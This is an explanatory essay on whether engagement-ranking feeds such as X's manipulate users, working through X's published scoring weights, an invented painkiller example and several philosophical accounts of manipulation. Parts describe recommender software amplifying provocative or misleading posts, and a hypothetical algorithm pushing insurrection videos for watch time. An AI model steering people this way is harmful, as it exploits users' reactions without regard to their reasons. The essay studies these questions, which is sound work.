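# Who manipulates when a recommender amplifies posts made by people: the ranker or the creator?

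## How a feed ranks posts that people wrote

A recommender system is software that picks which few items from a large collection a particular person will see. Social media companies use these systems to build the feed, the scrolling list of posts that users see when they open the app. Most of the posts come from other users. The people and organisations who make them are the creators, and the automated system that chooses and orders the posts is the ranker. The ranker determines which few of several thousand available posts a user will read, so a feed can steer what its users believe and do even if people wrote every post.

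When that steering looks like manipulation, people disagree about whom to blame. Some blame the ranker or the company that built it, and others blame the creators, who wrote the posts. Several of them may also be manipulating together, or nobody may be, if the feed merely sorts things that people were free to say. Choosing between these views requires knowing something about what a ranker does to a post.

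### From candidate posts to a score

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest platform to examine because it is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranker, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines the version that X released in 2025, about 615,000 lines of code, and traces the finished feed back to the components that produce it. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts resemble things the user has responded to before. Machine-learning models then score each candidate. Filters, which run both before and after the scoring, remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that other systems have flagged as unsafe. Finally, the system mixes in advertisements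 and other modules. The average X user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*.

The scoring stage decides most of the order. For each candidate the models estimate how likely this particular user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, and so on through a list of actions. The general name for such actions is engagement: user behaviour that the platform can measure, such as clicks, viewing time, likes, replies and shares. The models learn to make these estimates from records of what users did with earlier posts. The ranker then multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

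score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Posts with higher scores go nearer the top. Li and Gao (2026) report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the formula X published in 2023 gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. They also distinguish predicting what users will do from weighting those predictions, which matters for assigning blame. Estimating whether a user will reply is a forecast, which can be accurate or inaccurate. Counting a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like is the company's judgment about what the feed should favour, and the company can change it. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply from 13.5 to 5.

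Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that one viewer will take an action, but people often misread the weights as a way to compare actions that have already happened. After the August release, a claim spread that one report of a post cancels 468 likes, because a report had a weight of minus 234 and a like 0.5. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code and so not the strongest of sources, explains the error. Reports are rare, and if the ranker puts the chance that a given user will report a post at one in ten thousand, the score drops by 0.0234, slightly less than if the chance of a like fell by five percentage points.

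Multiplying a post's score does not necessarily multiply its audience by the same amount. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that the 2023 code multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four. Their reach might have grown by less or more than that, he explained, because showing a post affects what users do, and their behavior affects which posts are shown later. The code also adjusts scores after computing the sum. In the August 2026 version, according to JOPR, a post from someone the user does not follow keeps three quarters of its score, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5%.

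X has made public the outline of its ranking method and many of its weights, but not the predictions themselves. Narayanan wrote that X cannot publish its trained models without exposing users' data, and without those models an outsider cannot work out why a given post reached a given person. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the live code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X left out. The August 2026 release was much larger, but X held back the systems that use its language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

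### Feeds that anyone can post to

Netflix also ranks films, but it first decides which ones to carry. Cobbe (2022), in *Regulating Recommending*, calls this curated recommending. She uses closed recommending for a company that ranks only things it has produced or commissioned, as when a news organisation arranges its own articles for each reader. YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X practise open recommending, where anything a user uploads can be recommended by default. Someone at Netflix chose each title, so the company is clearly partly responsible for how it affects viewers. On an open platform, no employee may ever have looked at the post, so the case for blaming its author looks stronger.

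Cobbe disputes that inference. She argues that a conspiracy video that is hardly a public problem with ten viewers becomes one with ten million, so regulation should target the recommender rather than the upload. She grants that companies are broadly right to call their systems neutral about content. No term in the formula above refers to a post's topic, politics or truth. But companies aim to hold the attention they sell to advertisers, and shocking or divisive material often holds attention well, so a rule that ignores content can still systematically favour some kinds of content.

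Ranking by engagement has a reasonable defence. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), who want platforms to rank differently, accept in *Bridging Systems* that clicks and likes are often an effective stand-in for what people want to see. They object that when attention goes to whatever draws a reaction, creators have a motive to produce misleading or sensational posts.

### Ana, Ben, Cal and Noor

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, three people post about the side effects of a common painkiller. Ana, a pharmacist, explains what the evidence shows, how large the risk is and for whom, and gives no thought to the ranker. Ben believes the same things as Ana and wants his readers to believe them too, but he opens with a frightening line because he has noticed that such lines spread widely. Cal does not care whether his post is true. His income depends on reach (Cobbe notes that platforms'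 payment schemes tie creators' revenue to engagement), and he writes whatever will get it. Ana is a sincere creator, Ben an adapting one, and Cal a gaming one.

The platform scores posts by a short version of the real formula:

score = 1 × P(like) + 10 × P(reply) + 5 × P(share)

Replies count ten times as much as likes, the same ratio JOPR found in X's weights of August 2026. The ranker predicts the following for a typical user and for a nurse named Noor.

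| Post and viewer | P(like) | P(reply) | P(share) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, typical user | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Ben, typical user | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Cal, typical user | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 1.08 |
| Ana, Noor | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.40 |
| Ben, Noor | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Cal, Noor | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 1.08 |

The typical user sees Cal's post first, then Ben's, then Ana's. This user would most probably like Ana's post, but her lead over Cal in likes is worth 0.07 points, while Cal's lead in replies is worth 0.80. Noor sees Ana's post first because Noor often replies to posts about drug trials, a pattern the ranker has learned without needing a record of her profession. The posts and the ranking rule are the same for both users.

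The order of the three posts does not depend much on the weight the company chose for replies. With a weight of 5 instead of 10, the typical user's scores become 0.25 for Ana, 0.48 for Ben and 0.63 for Cal, and the order stays the same. Cal stays first until the weight falls to 2, where he and Ben tie, and below that Ben leads. Ana would come first if the platform counted only likes, but no reply weight puts her first as long as shares still count for 5. Li and Gao found a similar result when they simulated X's actual cut in the reply weight. The order of posts hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between old and new. They attribute this to the parts of the score being added together, which lets a post that is weak on one kind of engagement make up for it with another.

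Cal thrives on replies because people argue with him, which is not typical of unreliable creators on X. Li and Gao compared posts about the 2024 US election that had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the replies, reposts and quotations for posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46.4% for posts linking to high-credibility sites. A real Cal might therefore do better to seek reposts. The example requires only that he can easily draw some measurable reaction to which the company has given weight.

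### Amplification, compared with what?

Amplification is the extra reach that a post gets from ranking, compared with a stated baseline, so the claim that the ranker amplified Cal's post has no definite meaning without one. The post has the same score and the same place on the screen in each of the following three cases, but the amplification differs. Suppose the typical user follows Ana and Ben but not Cal. Compared with a feed that lists posts from followed accounts, newest first, every showing of Cal's post is amplification, because that feed would not have included it. Compared with a feed that puts the three posts in random order, the ranker has raised the post's chance of the top position from one in three to certainty. If the user does follow Cal, and Cal posted last, the newest-first feed would also have put his post at the top, so the ranker has added nothing to its position.

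Researchers commonly compare a ranked feed with one in time order. Among the earlier studies that Li and Gao review, an audit of how Twitter selected news and a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram both used a reverse-chronological feed for comparison. This is a sensible choice because platforms have run such feeds and some still offer them, but it isn't neutral. A feed in time order favours whoever posts most often, and Cal could post every hour. Switching to time order also doesn't undo the ranker's earlier influence on what creators wrote. If a researcher switches Noor to time order tomorrow, Ben's post will still open with the frightening line he wrote with the ranker in mind. The comparison captures selection, the ranker's choice among existing posts, but can miss adaptation, the changes that creators make to their posts because of the ranking.

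Ovadya and Thorburn find "amplification" ambiguous and prefer to speak of allocating attention, because attention is scarce and a user can take in only a small part of the available posts. Among the painkiller posts, Cal's gets first place, so Ana's cannot. But "amplification" is the usual term in the research, and it causes no confusion as long as the baseline is stated.

### Who manipulates whom?

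Persuasion and manipulation are both ways of influencing people. A pharmacist who tells a customer that a painkiller raises the risk of stomach bleeding, shows her the figures and lets her decide is persuading her. A salesman who wants her to buy a rival brand, and frightens her with the story of one patient's death while knowing that the two drugs are about equally safe, is manipulating her. The pharmacist gives her information relevant to her decision, while the salesman influences it in a way that has little to do with whether it is a good one. Many cases fall in between, including Ben's post, which opens with an appeal to fear but makes a claim that he believes and the evidence supports. Philosophers disagree about whether the difference lies in the influencer's aim, the means, or the effect on the other person's capacity to reason.

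The typical user opens the app and reads a post by Cal, who wrote it without caring whether it was true. The ranker uses people's past behaviour to predict how this user will react to each post, and the company has set it to count a predicted reply ten times as much as a predicted like. Because users do reply to people like Cal, the ranker puts Cal's post above one by a pharmacist who had the evidence right. Noor opens the same app and reads an honest explanation first because the ranker predicts that she is likely to react to it. The ranker doesn't consider whether the explanation is accurate. Who, if anyone, manipulates the typical user? If the ranker or the company does, does it also manipulate Noor?

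## Whether choosing among other people's posts can be manipulation

The ranker wrote none of the three posts about painkillers; it only put Cal's above the others on the typical user's screen. But people can manipulate by choosing what others read. An adviser who wants a war, for example, can show a minister only alarming reports, all written by other people. Whether a ranker does something similar depends on what makes an influence manipulative. Philosophers have proposed intent to trick, hidden influence, indifference to reasons, and bypassing the target's rational decisions. These proposals lead to different verdicts on the ranker, whatever one concludes about Cal.

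### An intention to trick

Most philosophers who work on manipulation think that the manipulator intends, consciously or not, to get someone to do something, and shows too little concern for that person as an agent. This summary comes from *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post about a paper by the philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson. On Robert Noggle's narrower view, a manipulator intends to trick people into violating some norm of belief, desire or emotion, for instance by getting them to believe something false or to feel more fear than the facts warrant. A salesman who frightens a customer with one patient's death fits this description, as does a scammer who texts someone while posing as a relative in need of money. The Delft philosopher Klenk grants in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) that Noggle's view handles such cases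 well.

Computer scientists have tried to define intention in a thin sense that could apply even to software like a ranker, which seems a poor candidate for intentions of any kind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews several of these attempts. Under a definition by Henry Ashton, a co-author of the paper, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The ranker roughly meets all four conditions when the result is the typical user replying to Cal. It could have put Ana's post first, the platform records replies, the model estimated the chance of a reply at 9%, and a likely reply raises the score by which the ranker orders posts.

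However, that score has no term for what the user believes or feels. So even in the thin sense, the ranker doesn't intend the user to hold a false belief about painkillers. On Noggle's view, it is therefore not manipulating anyone, even if many users end up misinformed.

Pepp and colleagues think that requiring intent for manipulation misses something, and they give the example of an imaginary engineer at Instagram. The engineer builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans of every political leaning far-right videos that call for insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise. Others find the videos repulsive but can't look away, and a few of them may buy a gun out of fear. The engineer foresaw none of this, so if manipulation requires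 intent, nobody manipulated those viewers.

A defender of the intent requirement can accept that result. The engineer may have been careless, and carelessness can do as much harm as manipulation without being the same thing. This reserves the word "manipulation" for cases like the salesman's. But it also treats the algorithm's behaviour as a kind of accident, which it wasn't. The algorithm kept showing the videos because they held people's attention, and it would have dropped them if they hadn't. Marcia Baron, whose view Carroll and colleagues also describe, requires less than Noggle does. She holds that the manipulator must intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how. A ranker with thin intentions could meet that standard.

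### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence. On their definition, which Klenk quotes in *(Online) Manipulation*, the target isn't consciously aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Manipulators often exploit people's weaknesses, but Klenk (2023) points out in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation* that Susser and colleagues regard this as a means of imposing hidden influence, not as what makes the influence manipulative. Their view fits how people commonly talk about manipulation and neatly separates it from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open, as when the pharmacist shows her figures or a robber shows his gun.

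Applying the view to a ranker requires deciding what must be hidden. X's weights are public but its trained models are private, so the general method of influence is open while its operation in a particular case is hidden. It is also hard to check what users are aware of. Carroll and colleagues note that the simplest approach, asking people whether a system has influenced them, may prompt them to say yes.

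Klenk rejects the hidden-influence view, and one of his counterexamples involves a ranked feed. Marianne is a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion and loyalty to one's own side, and she knows that the more radical people she follows are trying to provoke her. She still comes away with more resentment towards the media and the left. Klenk thinks this is manipulation even though Marianne sees it happening. He leaves open in that paper whether the algorithm is a manipulator as well as, or instead of, the people who wrote the posts.

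His more general objection, which doesn't rely on intuitions about Marianne, is that if manipulation must be hidden, influence stops being manipulation once its target sees through it. A ranker could then show two users the same post in the same position for the same reason, and manipulate only the one who had never read about ranking. A platform could reduce manipulation by explaining its formula, without changing the ranking. The obvious remedy would be to educate users, but Klenk objects that this puts the burden on the victims.

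Klenk has some sympathy with the reply that hiddenness is perhaps part of being manipulated, which depends on what goes on in the target, and not part of acting manipulatively. Someone can act manipulatively without succeeding, just as someone can lie without being believed. Klenk thinks this reply gives up the original claim, but the distinction is useful, and he builds on it in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), where he argues that manipulative behaviour may cause manipulated behaviour but each needs its own account. What a particular user knows about ranking therefore affects whether the ranker succeeds in manipulating that user, but doesn't settle whether the ranker acts manipulatively.

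### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account replaces hiding with a lack of concern. In 2020 Klenk, in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, set out two conditions for someone, M, to be manipulating someone else, S:

- M aims to have S exhibit some behaviour b through some method m.
- M disregards whether m reveals to S any reasons there may be for b.

To reveal reasons is to influence people by showing them what supports the belief or action one wants from them. Klenk's manipulator wants someone to do something, and would have used the same method even if it had not shown that person any reason to do it. A school that rearranges its cafeteria so that pupils take more of the healthy food meets both conditions. The pupils may have excellent reasons to eat it, but the school chose the arrangement for its effect, not to show them those reasons. So does a home seller who bakes cookies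 before a viewing to make the house smell pleasant, an example Klenk takes from Anne Barnhill. Neither the school nor the seller has to deceive or harm anyone.

In the painkiller example, S is the typical user, b is replying, and m is putting Cal's post at the top. This raises the question of whether a ranker can aim at anything. In 2020 Klenk answered that such software at least behaves as if it had aims, and that these intention-like states are enough for manipulation. His later definition does not require them. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) defines manipulation as influence aimed at a goal, where the purpose of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of means. The goal may be a function and need not be anyone's intention. A cancellation process that wears subscribers out has the function of keeping them, whether or not any one designer meant it to. YouTube's "watch next"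 feature has the function of keeping people watching, and Klenk argues that whether a video gives the user reasons to watch it plays no part in its selection.

The restatement also makes the test depend on why Cal's post is at the top of the screen, rather than on M's state of mind. The post is there because its predicted likes, replies and shares gave it the highest score. That score doesn't take into account whether the user has a reason to reply to Cal, keep reading him or believe him. On the 2024 version, the ranker therefore manipulates, and this conclusion doesn't depend on whether software has a mind.

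Klenk leaves some doubt about which reasons matter. His conditions concern reasons for b, the behaviour the manipulator wants. For an engagement ranker, b is a reply or another minute of viewing. Yet his 2024 article faults a recommender for not revealing reasons about whom to vote for, what to buy or what to believe. Ana's post gives good reasons to be careful with a painkiller but hardly any reason to reply to her. Under Klenk's definition, reasons for b are the ones that matter, but reasons for belief are closer to what worries people about feeds.

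### Whether maximising engagement crowds out revealing reasons

Klenk also argues that a system built to maximise engagement must be indifferent, because an intention to maximise a behaviour necessarily crowds out an intention to reveal reasons for that behaviour. Similarly, he says, nobody can intend both to leave a room and to remain in it. To intend something is to get ready to act in one direction, and one can't do that in two directions that exclude each other.

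The comparison doesn't fit, because leaving a room always rules out staying in it, whereas maximising engagement conflicts with revealing reasons on only some screens. Cal's post scores highest for the typical user, but Ana's scores highest for Noor. People often hold two aims that may conflict. A teacher can want the best possible exam results and also want her class to understand the subject, and she has to choose only where cramming would raise results more than teaching would.

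Something like crowding out does happen if the ranker strictly maximises engagement. A further aim of revealing reasons would still be possible, but it would affect only the order of posts with tied scores. Platforms don't have to rank this way, though. X already adjusts its scores for other purposes, such as marking down a second post by the same author. A company could also adjust them to favour posts that reveal reasons. Suppose it surveys users and trains a model to predict the chance that a reader will say a post gave them good grounds for a decision. For the typical user, again using invented numbers, the model predicts 0.30 for Ana's post, 0.20 for Ben's and 0.05 for Cal's. The company multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the result to the post's engagement score.

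| Weight on "good grounds" | Ana | Ben | Cal | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 1.08 | Cal |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.18 | Cal |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.23 | Ben |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.48 | 1.28 | Ana |

Whether engagement crowds out reasons now depends on a weight that the company sets. The table also shows that the two versions of Klenk's account can give different results. At a weight of 2, the ranker doesn't quite disregard reasons, because a rough measure of them enters every score, so it arguably doesn't meet the second condition of the 2020 version. But this user would see the same order without that measure. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk asks whether revealing reasons plays a decisive role in the choice. It plays no such role on this screen at a weight of 2, but at 4 the measure of reasons puts Ana first.

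Christopher Burr suggested to Klenk that the two aims might also fit together if a system revealed reasons because doing so is useful to it, for example by winning users' trust. Klenk accepts the point but replies that the system would still be manipulating, because it would reveal reasons as a means and would be unlikely to do so for its own sake. His example is Cronometer, a nutrition app that emails customers saying that most people who log an activity in their first week keep using the app. The email does give customers a reason to log something. But if the company sends it only because it works, Klenk thinks the accurate description is that the company chose whatever method made the behaviour most likely. He takes the same view of a politician, imagined by Moti Gorin, who uses rational arguments only because they happen to win votes.

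This reply sets a stricter condition than the definition does. Suppose a pharmacist explains the risks of each drug only because customers who understand their medicines come back to the shop. She makes sure her explanation reveals reasons, because her plan fails otherwise. She isn't manipulating by the 2020 definition, but she is if revealing reasons must be her final end. Klenk needs the stricter condition to count the pharmacist and the politician as manipulators, but not to count an ordinary engagement ranker as one. The ranker selects only for the predicted reaction, and Cal's post produces that reaction without relying on reasons.

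Klenk also argues that recommender software may manipulate however a company sets its weights. The software works with correlations, for example that people between 25 and 30 are often interested in travelling and like new experiences. On most philosophical theories, a person's reasons are not the same as their present desires, and one can't read them off from behaviour. So Klenk doubts that the software can understand reasons, and if it can't, it can't aim to reveal them and necessarily manipulates. But his later appeal to functions undercuts this argument. A smoke alarm has the function of warning people about fire without understanding fire. If a ranker can have the function of holding attention without understanding attention, it can also have the function of revealing reasons without understanding them, provided that people design it for that and correct it when it fails.

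### Whether the indifference account counts too much

An account of manipulation is clearly too broad if it implies that all such software necessarily manipulates, and Klenk admits that his account runs this risk. In 2020 he conceded that it counts many ordinary ways of influencing people as manipulative, perhaps more than we are used to. In 2024 he wrote that generative AI systems might count as necessarily manipulative, which would be unhelpful because it would blur the boundary between legitimate and illegitimate uses. He regards the problem as unsolved.

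Klenk's own examples provide a stronger case for the complaint. He rejects the old idea that manipulation is whatever lies between rational persuasion and coercion, because dressing up for a job interview lies there and doesn't look like manipulation. But suppose a candidate wears a suit because suits get people hired, with no thought of showing the panel why they should hire him. He meets both of Klenk's conditions, since he wants a certain behaviour from the panel and chose his method for its effect. Klenk could answer that the suit does reveal a reason to hire him, which is that he takes the job seriously. But then the smell of cookies might equally reveal that the seller takes care of the house, and Klenk's account would lose one of its main examples of manipulation.

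A radio station may arrange its songs to keep people listening, and a platform may offer a newest-first feed because some users would otherwise leave. Both choose how to present content based on how it will affect what people do. If that makes them manipulative, then calling an engagement ranker manipulative doesn't distinguish it from many practices that nobody objects to.

Klenk defends his account by saying that he uses the word "manipulation" without condemning anyone. A mother who promises her son chocolate if he goes to bed is manipulating him in this sense, and may be doing nothing wrong. Klenk thinks only that manipulation leaves a slight blemish where persuasion would have worked as well. In his 2023 paper, he adds that harm to the target and the target's vulnerability are relevant to how bad a case is, though they are not part of the definition. This makes the account consistent,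 but people usually ask who is manipulating them because they want to know whom to blame, and on Klenk's account the answer settles very little about blame.

To detect indifference, Klenk suggests working out what the influencer would have chosen if the aim had been to reveal reasons, and comparing that with the actual choice. The radio station might have played much the same songs, but the typical user's feed would have had Ana at the top instead of Cal. Klenk holds that an action either is or isn't manipulative, but the difference between the two choices can be large or small, and its size comes closer than a yes-or-no verdict to measuring what people object to in a feed.

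### Getting around people's rational decisions

Pepp and colleagues also drop the requirement of intent, but their account is narrower because they consider what the influence does to people. They first warn against treating every influence that bypasses rational decision-making as manipulation. In an example from Cardiff University's post, a man called Daniel is three months sober and has recently left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees someone who looks very like his former partner and is overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger's influence bypasses Daniel's rational decision-making, but it would be absurd to say the stranger manipulated him.

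They therefore add a condition about origins. A behaviour or feature manipulates if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if that tendency partly explains why it is there. The stranger's face does not manipulate Daniel, because it would be the same however he reacted to it. The Instagram algorithm shows insurrection videos partly because they get people to watch more of them than those people would rationally choose to, so it manipulates even though the engineer did not intend it to.

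Klenk, like Pepp and colleagues, asks what explains the influence. Klenk checks whether the explanation lacks the purpose of revealing reasons, while Pepp and colleagues, in their bypassing account, check whether it includes a tendency to get around people's judgment. On the bypassing account, the candidate in the suit and the radio station don't manipulate unless they succeed by getting around people's judgment.

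The ranker's case is less clear than the Instagram algorithm's. Cal's post is first because it tends to draw replies, but a reply doesn't by itself show that anything has bypassed the user's reason. A user who writes Cal a careful correction is reasoning, while one who sends an angry retort, but would on reflection have scrolled past, probably isn't. The predicted 9% covers both kinds of reply. Showing that the ranker manipulates would take evidence about why people react as they do, which its formula doesn't contain.

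Klenk thinks bypassing is the wrong test anyway. He argues that charm and peer pressure can manipulate people without bypassing their rationality, and that people often believe a credible witness without conscious deliberation, although the witness isn't manipulating them. His point about witnesses depends on taking "bypassing" to mean skipping conscious deliberation. The Instagram example suggests measuring it against what the person would rationally have chosen, and on that measure there is nothing wrong with trusting a good witness. This measure is hard to apply in practice because nobody has a record of what users would rationally have chosen, whereas platforms can count replies.

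### Passing on what other people wrote

A defender of the platforms can object to all of this by arguing that users make the claims and tell the frightening stories. The ranker only passes their words on, as a postman delivers letters that other people wrote.

Unlike a postman, who delivers each letter to the person named on the envelope, X's ranker picks a few posts for a user from a much larger pool, and nobody addressed most of them to that user in particular. The ranker contributes the choice of which post to show this reader at this moment. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, whose analysis Klenk follows, treat such systems as players in a repeated game with the user. The system doesn't need to write anything to play. It chooses an item to show, and perhaps its context, layout, order and timing. The user's response determines how well the system has done, and the system learns from it before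 choosing again.

Human cases show that choosing among other people's messages can be manipulation. In an example of Gorin's, which Klenk retells, Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion, and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her alcohol and describes the pleasures of being drunk, hoping she will relapse. Suppose instead that he says nothing himself and leaves other people's drinks advertisements on her desk whenever she has had a hard day. He is now only selecting other people's messages, but he is just as manipulative. Klenk similarly thinks that sharing fake news resembles manipulation more than deception, because people often share it to show which group they belong to, and the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain what they choose to share.

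Suppose, similarly, that Daniel opens an app and sees a photograph of the stranger who resembles his former partner. If the feed is in time order and she has just posted it, he has had bad luck. If the ranker showed it to him because it has learned that men like him linger over such faces late at night, the ranker is manipulating him, according to the bypassing account. In both cases the photograph is the same, and she posted it for her friends.

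The objection does limit what can be blamed on the ranker. The ranker didn't make Cal's claim, and it didn't produce the frightening line that opens Ben's post, at least not directly. It also does some of what the user asked for, since a user who follows Cal has asked for his posts. But that user has not asked to see them ahead of everybody else's whenever they are likely to start an argument. The ranker adds this priority, which is what one has to judge.

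### One recommendation or the whole rule

So far, "the ranker manipulates" could refer to a single act, such as showing Cal's post to the typical user this morning, or to the formula that produced this act and millions of others. We can't judge a single showing without knowing the rule behind it. A feed in random order would put Cal's post above Ana's and Ben's one time in three, and nobody would call that manipulation, although the user would see the same screen. Carroll and colleagues make a similar distinction when they define intent for software. They want to separate a system that behaves manipulatively by chance from one whose behaviour is part of a systematic pattern with a particular result.

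On the indifference account, whether each showing of a post is manipulative depends on whether the ranking formula is. Klenk's 2023 paper adopts what he calls a narrow reading, on which only the influencer's motivation counts. An influence that reveals reasons by chance is still manipulative, while a failed but honest attempt to reveal reasons is not. If the formula is indifferent, then every post it promotes, including Ana's, is part of an indifferent influence. This result is uncomfortable when the promoted post is honest and useful.

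The comparison Klenk proposes as a sign of indifference works much better for ranking rules than for single showings. Suppose that 100 people open the app, 90 like the typical user and 10 like Noor, and that a ranker meant to reveal reasons would have shown all of them Ana's post first. The actual ranker does so only for the 10 people like Noor. Someone who looked only at Noor's screen would find no sign of indifference. The sign appears when one compares many screens, although the same formula produced them all.

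Pepp and colleagues' account raises a different problem, because a ranker's tendency depends on how one describes its behaviour. Showing Cal's posts to people who have quarrelled with him before might tend strongly to bypass their judgment, but showing users whatever they are most likely to react to might do so only weakly, since the same rule also brings Noor her drug trials. The Instagram example avoids this problem because the algorithm shows nearly everybody the same sort of video. Real rankers show different people different things, so the account can support a verdict on some patterns in a ranker's output without supporting one on the whole.

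Some influence may not be visible in any single recommendation. A recommender can't get someone addicted in one step, as Carroll and colleagues remark, but one that maximises engagement over many steps could get more of it by changing the user along the way. It might draw people into a long video series that they keep watching because they have already put so many hours into it. In Carroll and colleagues' causal diagram, a system has an incentive to change users if a path runs from its present choice, through the user's later state of mind, to its later rewards. The painkiller formula has no such path. It scores each post on this user's predicted reaction to that post, so turning Noor into someone who argues more wouldn't raise today's score. A ranker that scored whole sequences of posts would have that incentive, though Carroll and colleagues stress that it might not act on it.

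The table gives the resulting verdicts on the ranker in the painkiller example, with its original weights and no term for good grounds.

| Account | What makes an influence manipulative | The ranking rule | Showing Cal's post first to the typical user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to trick (Noggle) | The influencer intends a mistake in belief, desire or emotion | Not manipulative: no term in the score stands for what users believe or feel | Not manipulative, even if the user ends up misinformed |
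| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | The target is unaware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it | Not manipulative towards users who can easily learn how the platform ranks | Manipulative if the user must be able to learn why this post came up |
| Indifference (Klenk) | The influence has a goal, and the purpose of revealing reasons doesn't explain the choice of means | Manipulative | Manipulative, as is every other showing under the same rule |
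| Bypassing (Pepp and colleagues) | The behaviour tends to bypass rational decisions and is there partly because of that tendency | Undecided: it depends on how often high scores come from reactions that users would not rationally choose | Manipulative if Cal's replies come mostly from such reactions |

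## When the promoted post itself gives good reasons

Noor opens the app and finds Ana's explanation of the painkiller's risks at the top of her feed. She reads it, thinks the evidence is sound and asks a question underneath. Most people would say that the feed has served her well. But on Klenk's indifference account, the ranker manipulates Noor as much as it manipulates the typical user, since the same indifferent formula chose the post each of them sees. Either this result counts against the account, or showing people an honest and well-argued post can manipulate them.

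### Revealing reasons by accident

Klenk accepts that a manipulator may reveal reasons by accident. On his view, the manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons, so one can test an influence by asking whether the influencer would still have chosen it in that case.

Whether the ranker would have chosen Ana's post for Noor's screen without its reasons depends on what else one imagines changing. If Ana had left out the evidence and only told people to be careful with the drug, the model would predict fewer replies from Noor, who replies to posts about drug trials because they give her something to discuss. If her predicted chance of replying fell from 8% to 4% and nothing else changed, the post's score would drop from 1.40 to 1.00, and Cal's post, at 1.08, would take first place.

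But suppose Ana had posted a photograph of her cat in a pharmacist's coat, and the model had predicted exactly the same likes, replies and shares from Noor. The photograph would score 1.40 and go to the top. Klenk needs this second reading. His manipulator uses whatever works, so the question is whether he would have used something that worked just as well and revealed nothing. The ranker would have. (Klenk's own illustration of the test contains what must be a slip. Klenk asks whether the designers of the meditation app Headspace would have chosen its reminders if these had not revealed reasons for being mindful, and writes that the answer "no" marks manipulation. The ground he gives is that the designers only wanted more engagement, which fits the answer "yes".)

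The first reading still matters in practice. Noor reacts mostly to good evidence, so a ranker that predicts her reactions will mostly show her good evidence, even though nobody designed it to do so. But this depends on how consistently she reacts to good evidence. Suppose she is more inclined to argue after a night shift, and the model learns this and raises its estimate of her chance of replying to Cal from 9% to 15%. Cal's score rises to 1.68 and his post goes first. Noor has as much reason to read Ana's post as before, so a colleague who chose posts for their evidence would have no reason to change the order.

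### A politician who argues well

Philosophers discussed the same problem between people before they discussed it in feeds. Many hold that manipulators must bypass or damage their targets' ability to reason. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues against this view, partly with the example of Candidate Green, who runs for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she said so. She asks polling experts which issues voters care about, adopts the popular position on each whether or not she supports it, and argues for these positions persuasively. After winning, she begins to carry out emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she manipulated her voters even if the popular policies were also the right ones, in which case they did what they had good reason to do, and did it for those reasons.

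Gorin's explanation starts from the philosopher Claudia Mills's remark that manipulators treat reasons as causal levers, caring whether a reason works and not whether it is good. Mills concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin points out that a good reason sometimes works better, and that someone who cares only about the effect will then use it. This is the best argument that the ranker manipulates Noor. It shows provocation to the typical user and evidence to Noor because those are what get each of them to reply.

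However, the example is persuasive partly because Green hides what she wants the presidency for, and not only because she is indifferent. Most of her voters would have objected if they had known. Suppose she has no secret plan. She wants to be president, finds out which policies people favour, argues well for those policies and then carries them out. Some people would still think her insincere, but others would say that she is doing what elected politicians are supposed to do. Klenk leaves out the emissions plan when he retells the story, and he claims only "a lingering sense" that a politician who used good arguments only because they were effective would be acting manipulatively. That is a weak basis for judging Noor's feed.

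Gorin's second example has the same complication. Someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and true information, but then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating you all along, even though every piece of advice was good. That verdict depends largely on the planned lie. A ranker that scores each post only on the reaction to that post has no such plan, but a company could have one. If it filled a newcomer's first month with posts like Ana's to build a habit, intending to replace them later with posts like Cal's, Ana's honest post would serve the same purpose as the good advice.

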